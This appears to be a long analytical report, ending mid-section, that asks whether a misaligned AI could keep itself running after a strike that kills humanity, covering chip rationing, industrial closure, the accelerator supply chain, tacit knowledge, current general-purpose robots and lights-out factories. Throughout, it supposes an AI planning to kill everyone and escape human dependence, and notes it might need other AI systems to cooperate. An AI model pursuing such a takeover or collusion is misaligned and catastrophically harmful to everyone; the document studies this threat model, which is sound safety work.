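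An AI could make its computing hardware last longer by switching most of it off. If it ran 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators and kept the rest as spares, it would lose about 200 a year at an annual failure rate of 20%. The spares would then last almost 500 years if they did not age in storage. Stored electronics are unlikely to survive that long, but this suggests that the number of chips would not be the first limit. The AI could bring many of the spares into use without a robot, because it can switch on an idle server over the network.

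In theory, fuel savings would be just as large. A tank that ran the full data centre for two days would run 1% of it for at most about 200 days, since cooling and other overheads wouldn't shrink quite in proportion. Diesel engines also need fresh oil and filters long before 200 days of continuous running. Rationing helps more with solar panels and hydro, because a small load lets the AI choose the best site and use the others for parts.

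Taking those parts from other machines would require hands, as would building new robots from the scrap. The AI could take pumps, fans and power supplies from idle servers, then from other data centres if it could reach them. Large transformers would be harder to replace. Denkenberger and colleagues note that they are difficult to move and that a custom replacement takes months or even years to arrive. That delay assumes the factories are still working. The AI could look for a spare of the right size at an abandoned substation, but it would need heavy transport to move it.

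All of these measures lengthen *T*, the time existing stocks last, but some also lengthen *B*, the time the AI needs to build replacements. An AI that switches off 99% of its accelerators has 99% less computing for designing a chip plant, directing robots and learning from failed trials. It might do better to use up its chips faster while it still has power and working machines to build with.

Salvage also adds no new chips. Rationing slows the losses, and moving parts between machines can keep more chips in use, but the stock keeps shrinking until the AI can manufacture replacements.

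## What work must machines do before an AI can replace its own parts?

An AI needs a chip plant to make new accelerators, and it needs other machines to make the plant's pumps, lenses and chemicals. Those machines wear out too. A system's closure is the share of the parts, materials and work it needs that its own machines can supply. Much of the thinking about closure comes from people who wanted to build industry on the Moon, where every missing part would have to arrive by rocket. An AI would face a similar problem after a strike on humanity, but it would have no outside supplier.

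### Von Neumann's machine and its free parts

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on machines that build copies of themselves. Freitas and Zachary (1981) list four properties that he thought such a machine should have. It must be able to carry out any computation, because it has to follow complex instructions. It must be able to handle the kinds of material and energy it consists of. It must be able to build any machine that can be made from a given set of parts, and it must itself be one of those machines.

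Von Neumann imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with a memory tape that specifies which part it needs next. The machine picks up a part, checks it, and joins it to the others if it is right or throws it back if it is wrong. Once the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on. Copying the tape answers an old objection, that a machine would need a description of itself which contained a description of the description, and so on for ever. The tape only has to describe the body, because the machine can copy the tape without describing it.

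Von Neumann proved that a more abstract version, on a grid of simple cells, had all four properties, so a machine that copies itself is logically possible. But the machine in the sea of parts finds its parts ready-made, which means that most of the manufacturing has already been done. He knew that this could make the problem trivial. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. An AI with a warehouse of new servers and a robot to plug them in would be close to that case, and it could keep running only until the warehouse was empty.

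### The lunar factory and the three kinds of closure

The NASA volume came out of a 1980 summer study, whose team designed a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-tonne "seed". Its robots would mine lunar soil, extract metals and other elements, and make 100 tonnes of the factory's own components each year. The team asked whether such a factory could achieve closure of matter, energy and information, meaning that it could make its own parts and power and direct the work.

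People on Earth could have supplied some of the information by steering the robots remotely. A surviving AI, by contrast, might be able to direct a factory but lack the machines to build one.

Making every kind of part is not enough. The factory also has to make enough of each part, and make them fast enough.

Filling one gap can also open another. If a factory can't make ball bearings, its designers can add a bearing-grinding machine, but that machine has parts of its own, and the factory may not be able to make those either. Suppose the original design has *n* kinds of part, and each one requires on average *r* new kinds of part to make it. If the same ratio holds at every round, the full list is

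*n* + *nr* + *nr*² + … = *n*/(1 − *r*), provided *r* is less than 1.

The list ends up twice as long as the original at *r* = 0.5 and ten times as long at *r* = 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't reach closure. NASA points out that the world economy clearly passes this test, because people and their existing machines already make all the machines there are. In 1982, nobody knew how much smaller a self-sufficient economy could be. In 2026, Cotra was still asking for somebody to map the production chain.

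The team estimated that a factory made from 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product to extract everything it needed. A factory using the 84 elements in the team's estimate for US industry would have to process almost 3,000. Yet both designs could get more than 90% of their materials from 14 kilograms of soil or less per kilogram of product. Because extracting the last few per cent required processing so much more soil, the team thought it might be better to stop at 90–95% and import the rest.

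Those ratios apply to lunar soil. Earth has concentrated ores and would have a lot of scrap after a strike, so the last few per cent of materials could be much easier to obtain here. A simple design would still be an advantage. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a later lunar factory, designed by Gregory Chirikjian, that makes its parts by casting. Castings can serve as moulds for more castings, whereas a factory that shaped its parts with lasers would also have to make lasers.

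### How far a stock of outside parts goes

Let *C* be a system's closure, measured by mass. Every tonne it produces then uses up 1 − *C* tonnes of parts that it can't make. If it has a stock *V* of those outside parts, its total production before they run out is

*V*/(1 − *C*).

The table shows this calculation for a stock of 100 tonnes. The last column applies if the parts are used to maintain a 1,000-tonne industry that replaces a tenth of its mass each year.

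| Closure | Outside parts per tonne produced | Total production | Years of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 kg | 1,000 tonnes | 10 |
| 95% | 50 kg | 2,000 tonnes | 20 |
| 99% | 10 kg | 10,000 tonnes | 100 |

Going from 90% to 99% closure makes the stock of outside parts last ten times as long if an industry stays the same size, but it helps a growing industry less. If a 100-tonne seed put all its production into expansion and nothing wore out, 100 tonnes of outside parts would let it double about three and a half times at 90% closure and fewer than seven times at 99%. An AI that only wanted to keep going could therefore operate with imperfect closure for much longer than one that wanted to expand. Cotra's test of self-sufficiency requires indefinite growth, so an industry with closure below 100% would eventually fail it.

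The formula gives only an upper limit on production, because it treats all outside parts as interchangeable, while in practice production stops when any one of them runs out. Suppose that at 99% closure each tonne of production needs 9 kilograms of bearings and 1 kilogram of chips, and that the stock holds 95 tonnes of bearings and 5 tonnes of chips. The chips run out after 5,000 tonnes of production, half of what the formula gives, with 50 tonnes of bearings left over. Parts can also spoil in storage, which matters if they have to last a century.

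However, a surviving AI's stock could be far larger than 100 tonnes. It would include every spare part, vehicle and appliance people left behind, if the AI's machines could reach them and remove the useful parts.

### Why chips are usually the missing part

Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that a factory making products other than copies of itself could supply 90–96% of its own needs. Engineers called the remaining parts "vitamin parts" because a factory needs them in small amounts but can't make them. NASA lists microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. They take a lot of equipment to make but weigh little, so a rocket can carry many of them.

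Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, say nearly full closure is "vastly easier" than full closure because chipmaking equipment would be heavy to launch and making more of it would take up much of a young industry's capacity. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about spacecraft. In theory the probe could copy all of its systems, but the machines for making electronics are so large and complex that the design has it carry some components from Earth.

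Partial closure is a reasonable choice when Earth can keep sending parts, but the cost rises as the industry grows. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) gives an example of 80% closure, in which a fifth of the mass of each new factory has to come from Earth. In the model of Metzger and colleagues, within a few decades even the tiny chips become too expensive to launch. The lunar industry therefore makes 90% of its own electronics at first, then 95%, 99% and finally 100% over successive generations of machinery. This requires 80 tonnes of construction equipment to build dust-free laboratories, as well as lithography machines that at first contain chips from Earth.

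Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and it assumes that robots will eventually build lithography machines as easily as people do. It also assumes that people on Earth will steer the early robots and supply the technical knowledge. Its most useful idea for a surviving AI may be that the first lunar chips could be much cruder than Earth's, since an AI needs only accelerators that can run it, not the best on the market.

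### From quartz to a working accelerator

An accelerator begins as quartz and metal ore. Furnaces turn quartz into silicon, and chemical plants purify it until only traces of other elements remain. Crystal growers melt the silicon in a crucible, draw out a single large crystal and saw it into wafers. The quartz used to make silicon is common, but the crucible needs rarer quartz that is pure enough not to contaminate the melt, and most of that comes from mines around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. A handful of companies make most of the wafers, and the largest are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan. Mines and smelters also supply copper for the chip's wiring and tin for its solder.

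The wafers then go to a fab. Machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface and add new material, repeating this for dozens of layers. Japanese companies supply most of the advanced photoresist. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. These machines produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin and focus it with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Each machine weighs well over 100 tonnes, more than NASA's entire lunar seed.

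Most advanced accelerators come from the fabs of one company, TSMC of Taiwan. Google and others design their own chips, but Cotra, in the debate with Lee, calls TSMC the bottleneck for making them. A wafer goes through more than 1,000 steps over about three months in the fab. If each of 1,000 steps had a 99.9% chance of leaving a chip undamaged, only about 37% of the chips would survive them all. At 99.99% per step, about 90% would. A fab can redo some failed steps, but small errors in its settings can still ruin most of its output.

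The finished wafer goes to packaging, where machines cut it into separate chips and mount each processor beside stacks of fast memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of that memory. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, makes most of the insulating film used in the base under the chips. Technicians then test the accelerator, fit it into a server, and connect the server to power, coolant and network cables.

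A surviving AI could avoid some of these steps. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, Nvidia's leading accelerator in 2020, without using extreme ultraviolet light. Chips of that generation do less work for the same electricity than newer ones, but an AI could run on them. It would still need older lithography machines, which also come from only a few companies, but each machine can print chips for many years if somebody services it and has the spare parts.

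The number of chips might not be much of a problem. An AI running on 1,000 accelerators that last five years would have to replace about 200 a year. One standard wafer holds around 60 of the largest processors, so even if half of them were faulty, seven wafers a year would be enough. But the AI would still need quartz furnaces, crystal growers, photoresist, lithography and memory to make those seven wafers. It could reduce the number of chips it makes much more easily than the number of different things it has to know how to make.

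### How much of the work needs a body?

People now supply labour as well as parts and materials. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has estimated what kinds of labour a machine economy would have to replace. He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017 (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he uses such tables to work out how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself.

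In July 2026 he examined the tasks that this economy would involve. He assumed present production methods, with chips and robots in place of workers. He removed most consumer industries and services, because an economy that produces only more of itself wouldn't need them, and kept construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers. He then divided the remaining occupations into tasks using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each job, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it.

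| Kind of task | Share of labour | What could replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, or work no longer needed | Over half | AI without a body |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors and direct control |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Cameras and other sensors |
| Work that needs movement and dexterity | 33% | Robots |

About half of the manual work is done in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit the machines. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction. The remaining 18%, or about 6% of all the labour, is installation, maintenance and repair. Binder thinks this work is especially hard to automate because every breakdown is different and the broken part is often in a cramped space.

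All of this assumes human-level AI. Binder asks whether an AI that could do essentially any remote job would know what machines to build for the physical jobs, and he says present systems aren't close to that level. Even with such an AI, he guesses, we would still fail to automate a few per cent of tasks if we had to automate everything today. The hardest would be tasks done by feel and out of sight, such as plugging in a connector behind a panel, and tasks involving floppy things, such as electrical cables. Machines can cut, strip and splice cables, but none can lay out a complete set of them from end to end.

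Binder gives reasons to expect that remainder to shrink. An AI could design equipment with parts that slide into place on pins, or swap out a whole module and repair it on a bench. These reasons are more convincing for new factories than for old ones. A surviving AI would inherit power stations and chip plants designed for human hands, and would have to keep them running until it could build something better. He accepts that some old equipment would stay hard for robots to service and that owners might scrap it, but an AI could not safely scrap an old cooling system unless it already had another.

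Binder's percentages also measure only the amount of work, so a job that takes one technician an hour a month barely registers, even though a fab may stop without it. The 2017 tables describe American industry, but much of the work of making an accelerator happens in Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands. Binder says he didn't go through the construction tasks one by one to see which machines could do them.

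Binder isn't very worried about the last few per cent because the economy he describes still has people in it. He argues that if people must do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, since automation frees people from the other 19. This is the closure formula applied to labour, with human workers as the "outside parts". When *C* is 95%, 1/(1 − *C*) is 20. If an AI killed everyone, there would be no workers left to do the tasks its robots couldn't. Those tasks hardly slow Binder's industrial boom, but they could stop the AI's industry altogether unless it had found a way to avoid them all.

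### Know-how that nobody has written down

An AI could have all the right machines and still not know how to use them. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Practical knowledge that workers have not written down is called tacit knowledge. Lee sees similar cases throughout the economy.

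One of Cotra's two answers is that companies will already have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding, to train AI systems on these tasks, because automating the work is profitable. Lee wasn't sure automation would be profitable. He expected that chip factories had already automated most of their routine tasks and that people were there largely to fix machines. Replacing those people would save their salaries but might not make the factory much faster.

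Cotra replied that the profit would come mainly from building more fabs. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that a shortage of trained people is a recurring problem when the United States tries to bring chipmaking home. Lee suggested that the real obstacle might be the difficulty of passing on Taiwanese expertise. That would support both sides, because the knowledge would be hard to transfer and companies would have a strong reason to pay for an AI that could learn it. Lee agreed that people would be working on this.

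Training on the job would give an AI the knowledge it needs to have before any strike. But the AI that learned to run the fab might not be the one planning to kill everyone. A misaligned AI at one company would then have to obtain the know-how from AI systems at many others, or get those systems to cooperate.

Cotra also answers that AIs may become very good at learning unfamiliar work. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Binder similarly argues that an AI that could do every remote job must already have picked up a lot of tacit knowledge. He also suspects that existing text and video contain more of this knowledge than people think. Some of what Lee describes is on record, since a fab's computers store the settings for its machines. They are less likely to store a technician's reasons for changing a setting, or what the technician noticed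 before a pump failed.

Trial and error takes time even for a fast learner. If a wafer takes three months to go through a fab, an AI could complete only about 20 full production runs, one after another, in five years, AI Impacts' low estimate for a GPU's life. It could learn much more than those runs alone would teach it by running many experiments at once and testing single steps without waiting for a finished chip. But it would also use up wafers, chemicals and machine parts that it might not be able to replace. Lee's "decades" is a guess about people who had never worked in a fab. An AI might well be quicker, but it would have to succeed before its chips wore out, and without the wider economy that would still supply Lee's people.

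Collier also argued that companies have an obvious reason to train an AI to run a TSMC fab, but much less reason to train one for each of the thousands of obscure components further up the supply chain. Cotra expects AI systems to learn such jobs together through very broad training, much as they learned writing, coding and answering questions at around the same time. She expects general-purpose robots to learn to work in mines and power plants and do repairs this way, and to handle tasks that nobody trained them for.

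## What can general-purpose robots do today?

A general-purpose robot is one that a person or an AI can assign many different physical tasks without rebuilding it or reprogramming it by hand for each. In late 2026 the best of these robots can tidy a room they have never been in, fold laundry and sort car parts. They fail much more often at unfamiliar tasks than at ones they trained on, and they usually work more slowly than people. Developers mostly test them on household chores and on carrying parts around factories, but an AI that outlived humanity would need them to repair industrial equipment.

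The main change since 2024 is that robots need less extra training for each job. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops control models for robots, released its first model, π0, in October 2024. It could fold laundry only after further training on that task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single successor model that folds laundry, builds boxes and makes espresso about as well as the company's separate specialist models.

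Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids (robots of roughly human shape), has taken a similar step. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), Figure's Helix 02 model could unload a dishwasher but relied on data from the places where the robot would work. Helix 2.5, which Figure released in September 2026, can work in homes from which it has no data.

### How the control models work

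Most leading systems combine a slow model that interprets the scene with a fast one that controls the body. A large model can work out that a cup belongs in the dishwasher, but it takes too long to react when the cup starts to slip. In Figure's *Helix*, the slow model passes a compact description of the goal to a fast controller, which adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes an added layer that controls the whole body. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments with varied conditions so that the skills would carry over to real robots.

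π0.7 works in several steps. Given an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", a planning model chooses the next small task, perhaps opening the fridge door. An image generator can then draw what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later, which shows details that the words leave out, such as how to grip the handle. The main model compares this picture with the current camera views and produces 50 movement commands. On most of the company's robots these cover one second, but the robot carries out only the first 0.3 to 0.5 seconds' worth before switching to newer commands.

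Much of the training is imitation. People control robots from a distance, which is called teleoperation, while computers record the images and movements. Physical Intelligence then adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

max over *θ* of E[log *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *o*, *C*)].

Here *a* is the next stretch of recorded movement, *o* is the latest readings from the cameras and joint sensors, and *C* is the prompt. E is the average over all the recordings.

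A model trained this way will copy mistakes as readily as good work. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, then prompt the model at run time for quality 5 and no mistakes. In their laundry tests, models trained with these labels kept improving as the team added lower-quality recordings, while models without them could get worse. An AI with working robots could therefore learn from failed repairs, as long as it could tell which ones had failed.

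Developers also use reinforcement learning and simulation. Physical Intelligence first trained specialist models by reinforcement learning, then included recordings of their work in π0.7's training data. π0.7 then folded laundry and built boxes faster than the specialists did. Google DeepMind uses its Gemini 4 Argon model to turn camera recordings of a real scene into thousands of simulated trials, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

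Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to each command, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Robots that depend on a distant server would stop working if a strike brought down the network. An AI could avoid this by running a smaller model nearby. This is plausible because π0.7 has only about five billion parameters.

### Unfamiliar rooms and unfamiliar tasks

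Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes around San Francisco. It trained the robot on three chores elsewhere and made no adjustments for each home. An attempt counted only if the robot finished the whole chore, and any human intervention for safety made it a failure. Infobae gives the scoring rules:

| Chore | What the robot had to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | Put 13–15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
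| Folding towels | Bring the four corners of each towel within an inch of each other | Three minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | Place the pillows and smooth the duvet | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

Figure's robot completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* by the Kommersant commentator Леви. These are Figure's own results, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that they have not been independently peer-reviewed.

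Whole-task scoring is strict, so a robot can be quite good at each small action and still leave nearly half its jobs unfinished. If the 56% average applied to a room with 14 toys, and the robot's chances with each toy were independent, its success rate per toy would be 0.56^(1/14), or about 96%. Unfinished jobs are a serious problem in repairs, since a pump with one bolt missing may leak.

Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks from its training, but only 60–80% of the time at new tasks or on robots it has not used for that task. It managed some short new tasks immediately, such as pressing the plunger of a coffee maker, but not longer ones. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a job of up to five minutes, when it was simply asked to. It succeeded much more often when a person talked it through the steps, and the company could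 then use those instructions to train a planner that worked without the person.

This is encouraging for an AI that knows how to do a repair but has never done one, since it could give the instructions itself. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is hard to measure precisely, because Ai and colleagues' dataset is so large that they cannot always tell whether a task is new to the model.

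### Paid work and its pace

Factories provide better evidence than homes of what robots can do repeatedly, but the job is easier there because the parts and layout change little from day to day.

At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 humanoids running Gemini Robotics 2.5 took loose parts from bins and arranged them in trays in the order the production line needed. The robots had a 96% success rate, according to Infobae. That rate is more impressive if a success means filling a whole tray than if it means placing one part. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult, UA.News reports. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, adds that developers have to trade accuracy at particular jobs against the range of jobs a robot can do.

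City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a longer trial at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, where about a dozen Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts with a success rate above 98%. Each load takes a humanoid 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm. Each humanoid therefore handles roughly 90 to 100 parts an hour. At a 98% success rate, it would fail about twice an hour, and a person would have to step in that often if someone had to fix every failure.

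The dozen robots handled more than 60,000 parts in a year. One robot working continuously at 40 seconds a part could have handled that many in four weeks, so the dozen must have spent most of the year idle, in training or under adjustment. At first they couldn't hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Oil stains, changing light and people walking past also caused problems that hadn't appeared in laboratory tests. A surviving AI would have to expect similar problems whenever it sent robots into an unfamiliar plant.

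In a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, Figure's robots moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That is about one part every 50 seconds. BMW added barriers and improved its mobile network for the pilot.

Other companies are still testing robots or planning to use them. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the warehouse operator GXO could take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years if trials succeed. Volvo is training wheeled AEON robots in Belgium to place parts in two fixtures and aims to use them in production from mid-2027, according to eWEEK's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot*. Most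 of this work is picking things up and putting them in the right place, and the people nearby still maintain the machines.

### Hands and touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that nobody has yet built a robot hand that is skilful across a wide range of tasks, and that present training methods won't give humanoids such skill. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which let a person sense how firmly they are gripping something and whether it is slipping. A video of a skilled mechanic doesn't record these sensations, so a model could train on thousands of hours of such videos without learning how a bolt feels just before its thread strips.

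Binder replies that most work doesn't need a hand as good as ours. People can do many jobs in mittens, though slowly. People with numb fingertips fumble, but they can still pick up a full glass if they watch what they are doing. His best example is the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and gives almost no sense of touch. People use it to farm, weld and work in construction. Physical Intelligence's results support this view, because π0.7 used only simple two-finger grippers.

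The prosthesis example shows that a crude gripper can be enough when a human brain controls it. It is weaker evidence about jobs where the worker can't see, which Binder himself counts among the hardest to automate. Many people with a hook also have a natural hand to help, and the cable gives them some sense of how hard they are pulling.

Developers have started to work on touch. Helix 02's hardware includes fingertip sensors and palm cameras that can see an object when the hand blocks the robot's main view. Google DeepMind trained its latest model partly on 5,000 hours of handling data that include touch, and Apollo 2's five-fingered hand can move in 22 independent ways. Brooks's complaint that developers ignore touch is less true than it was, but robot hands still have far fewer touch sensors than the 17,000 receptors in a human hand.

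### Batteries, loads and breakdowns

Battery life is probably the easiest hardware problem for an AI to manage. AEON runs for five hours on a charge and swaps its own battery in a minute, so a few spare batteries and a charger could keep it working around the clock. Agility Robotics aims to have its next Digit robot work 20 hours a day by charging it quickly.

Strength is more of a limitation. eWEEK reports that AEON can carry 8 kilograms continuously and 15 for short periods, while a server with eight accelerators can weigh more than 100 kilograms. Human technicians lift such a server with a lifting trolley, and a robot could do the same if it could line the trolley up with the rack. Industrial arms can lift over two tonnes, but most are bolted to the floor.

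Reliability is the most important hardware question for a surviving AI and the hardest to answer from published results. City News Service reports that the Kuavo robots' average time between failures meets the required standard, but a standard that suits a factory with technicians and a supplier may be much too low for a factory with neither. Purchase price is also a poor guide to repair costs. 1X sells its NEO home robot for $20,000, but a cheap robot that often needs a new gearbox could cost more to maintain than an expensive one that doesn't. For an AI with no suppliers, repairs would use up spare parts and robot labour rather than money.

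### Do minds or bodies hold robots back?

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids aren't more useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their control systems, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. She argues that if AI could operate today's humanoid bodies well, it might soon have many of them, because companies were already making thousands or tens of thousands a year. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that about 16,000 were made in 2025, though most could do little useful work.

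Lee thinks robots' bodies fall short as well. He doubts their hands and balance, and he is especially concerned about energy use, durability and repair. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is uneconomical however clever it is. He compares the problem to that of Starship's small delivery robots, which he saw on a university campus six years earlier. They seemed to work well and needed no great breakthrough, yet they still aren't everywhere. He suspects the reasons are reliability, maintenance and thin profits.

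One way to separate the two problems is to keep the body the same and change what controls it. Figure did this by training two versions of its model on identical data for the three chores, after first training one of them on a large collection of recordings of human behaviour. That version succeeded 56% of the time and the other 9%. The robot was the same in both cases, so better training alone made it about six times as successful, which supports Cotra.

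A person can also control the robot. Ai and colleagues asked ten expert teleoperators to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms that none of them had used for this task. The model π0.7 had not been trained to fold laundry with those arms either. The people succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. Because the results were so close, the remaining failures may be partly due to the arms or the way people control them. That fits Lee's view better, although the operators would probably have improved with practice.

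Teleoperation also shows what robot bodies can do before their software is ready. Binder describes a demonstration in which a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset used NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle and fold laundry. The demonstration didn't show autonomy, but the robot's body was evidently adequate for these chores. According to Market Business News, 1X will sell NEO with only basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert for harder jobs. Binder adds that poor software also slows hardware development, because there is little point in building a better body that nothing can control.

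The evidence favours Cotra on how many kinds of task a robot can attempt, but leaves Lee's worry about durability largely unanswered. Both matter to an AI planning a strike. If robots are limited by how well they are controlled, installing a better model could immediately make existing ones much more useful. Worn gears would still have to be replaced, so the AI would need spare parts and something to fit them. Lee thinks good hands may matter less than cheap, reliable bodies, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs, but an AI that survived the strike would at first have to use existing machines as they were.

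### Servers, pumps, cables and other robots

**Replacing a failed server** is the closest of these jobs to what robots already do. At a Shanghai trade fair in 2026, Flexiv Robotics showed an arm that used vision and force sensing to plug memory cards and cooling fans into running servers. A local factory already uses Flexiv's system to fit memory cards, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. AgiBot demonstrated its Genie G2 robot doing the delicate job of inserting optical modules, which connect servers to fibre-optic cables.

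These demonstrations cover some of the most precise movements, but not the whole repair. A robot would also have to find the right server, unplug its cables and perhaps its coolant hoses, slide it out without damaging the servers next to it, and connect the replacement. But data centres have flat floors and rows of similar equipment, so a robot that learned the job could repeat it many times.

**Repairing a pump** is much less predictable. A technician has to close the valves, drain the pump, loosen bolts that may have rusted, replace a bearing or seal, align the shaft and check for leaks. Robots have shown they can position loose parts, and automatic screwdriving stations can detect a crossed thread from the resistance, but most of the job hasn't been demonstrated. Binder found few examples of tool use or forceful work in the teleoperation datasets he examined, though he wasn't sure whether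 the robots couldn't do these tasks or researchers hadn't tried them. Replacing the whole pump would avoid the fiddliest steps if the AI had a spare and a way to lift it.

**Splicing a cable** is partly automated. A splicing machine aligns and fuses two glass fibres, but a technician normally strips, cleans and places the ends. Laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps. Apollo 2 has tied a ribbon in a bow, which shows some skill with soft materials, but a damaged cable may be stiffer and heavier than a ribbon, and hidden inside a wall. City News Service reports that humanoids are not expected to assemble wiring in car factories, which are easier to work in than crawl spaces, for at least eight years.

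**Repairing another robot** combines the difficulties of the other three, since it involves small connectors, cables and worn mechanical parts. AEON's battery swap is a very limited example of a robot replacing one of its own parts. Replacing a worn elbow motor would mean opening the joint, disconnecting wires, fitting a new motor and recalibrating the arm. The robots in the home and factory trials did nothing like this. Makers could simplify the job by designing arms that come off in one piece, but the AI would still need spare arms.

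If a robot works for *M* hours between breakdowns and each repair takes *R* hours of robot labour, the fleet must spend *R*/*M* of its working time on repairs. A repair that takes a person four hours might take a robot ten, judging by the Kuavo's pace. If each robot broke down every 100 working hours, repairs would take up 10% of the fleet's time, which an AI could tolerate, but if each broke down every ten hours, repairs would take up all of it.

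That assumes robots can fix every fault. If they can fix only a share *q* of breakdowns, the average robot works for

*M*/(1 − *q*)

hours before it suffers one that no robot can repair. With a breakdown every 100 hours and 90% of them repairable, that is 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. At 99% it is 10,000 hours, a little under 14 months. The AI could take parts from dead robots to keep others going, but only for the kinds of repair its robots could already do.

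## How far do factories, chip plants, mines and power stations run without staff?

Specialised machines already run parts of some factories overnight or over a weekend with nobody on the floor. People still prepare those runs, maintain the machines and deal with faults that the software can't clear. Similarly, in mines, power stations and data centres, computers and remote operators do much of the routine running, and people with tools do most of the repairs.

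### What "lights-out" means

Lights-out manufacturing is production that runs for a stated period with no workers on the factory floor. The period usually ends when the machines run out of material, wear out a tool or develop a fault they can't clear.

A small example is the 3D-printing company Athena 3D. When a print finishes at night, a robot arm moves the plate it sits on to a rack and fits a clean one, according to Machine Design's *Barely There*. Software then starts the next job. With 12 clean plates and prints that take four hours each, one printer could work for 48 hours before somebody had to restock the plates. Athena's technicians have moved to quality control, maintenance and managing the process.

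Siemens, which sells factory software, says that lights-out cells, meaning small groups of machines, are more common than lights-out factories. It considers a lights-out factory easy to achieve for simple mass production of a standard product on a fixed schedule, and harder for anything else. The American trade association AMT similarly says in *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021) that individual lights-out processes are a more realistic goal for most manufacturers than whole factories.

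### FANUC's robot factory

The usual example of a whole lights-out factory belongs to FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controls. FANUC started its first fully automated line in 2001. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*, citing CNN Money, reports that by 2003 FANUC's plant near Mount Fuji ran unsupervised for up to a month while robots built about 50 other robots a day. AMT repeated both figures in 2021, so a claim about the newest factories may rest on a 2003 report.

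Even then, the "unsupervised" site probably still had people in it. BLDGBLOG (2010) quotes a description of a FANUC factory floor as big as a football field where a visitor might see four people. Industrial Automation India, a trade publication, accepts the 30-day figure but says people do the preventive maintenance, programming and supervision.

FANUC claims less for its factories than its reputation suggests. In *Factories*, it claims "long hours of continuous unmanned machining" but gives no number of days. At its Tsukuba plant, robots assemble tool changers automatically, but FANUC says that many of the robots assembling spindles, the rotating shafts of machine tools, work alongside people. FANUC says that in June 2024 it moved its machining into one new factory, where it has automated the supply of cutting fluid and the changing of the jaws that grip the metal. So more than 20 years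 after its first lights-out line, the company was still automating manual tasks.

FANUC comes unusually close to having robots build robots. Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, counted 20 factories and more than 2,700 working robots at its Mount Fuji site, where the company does its own casting, machining and painting. But it still buys raw metal and chips from other companies.

### Xiaomi's phone and car factories

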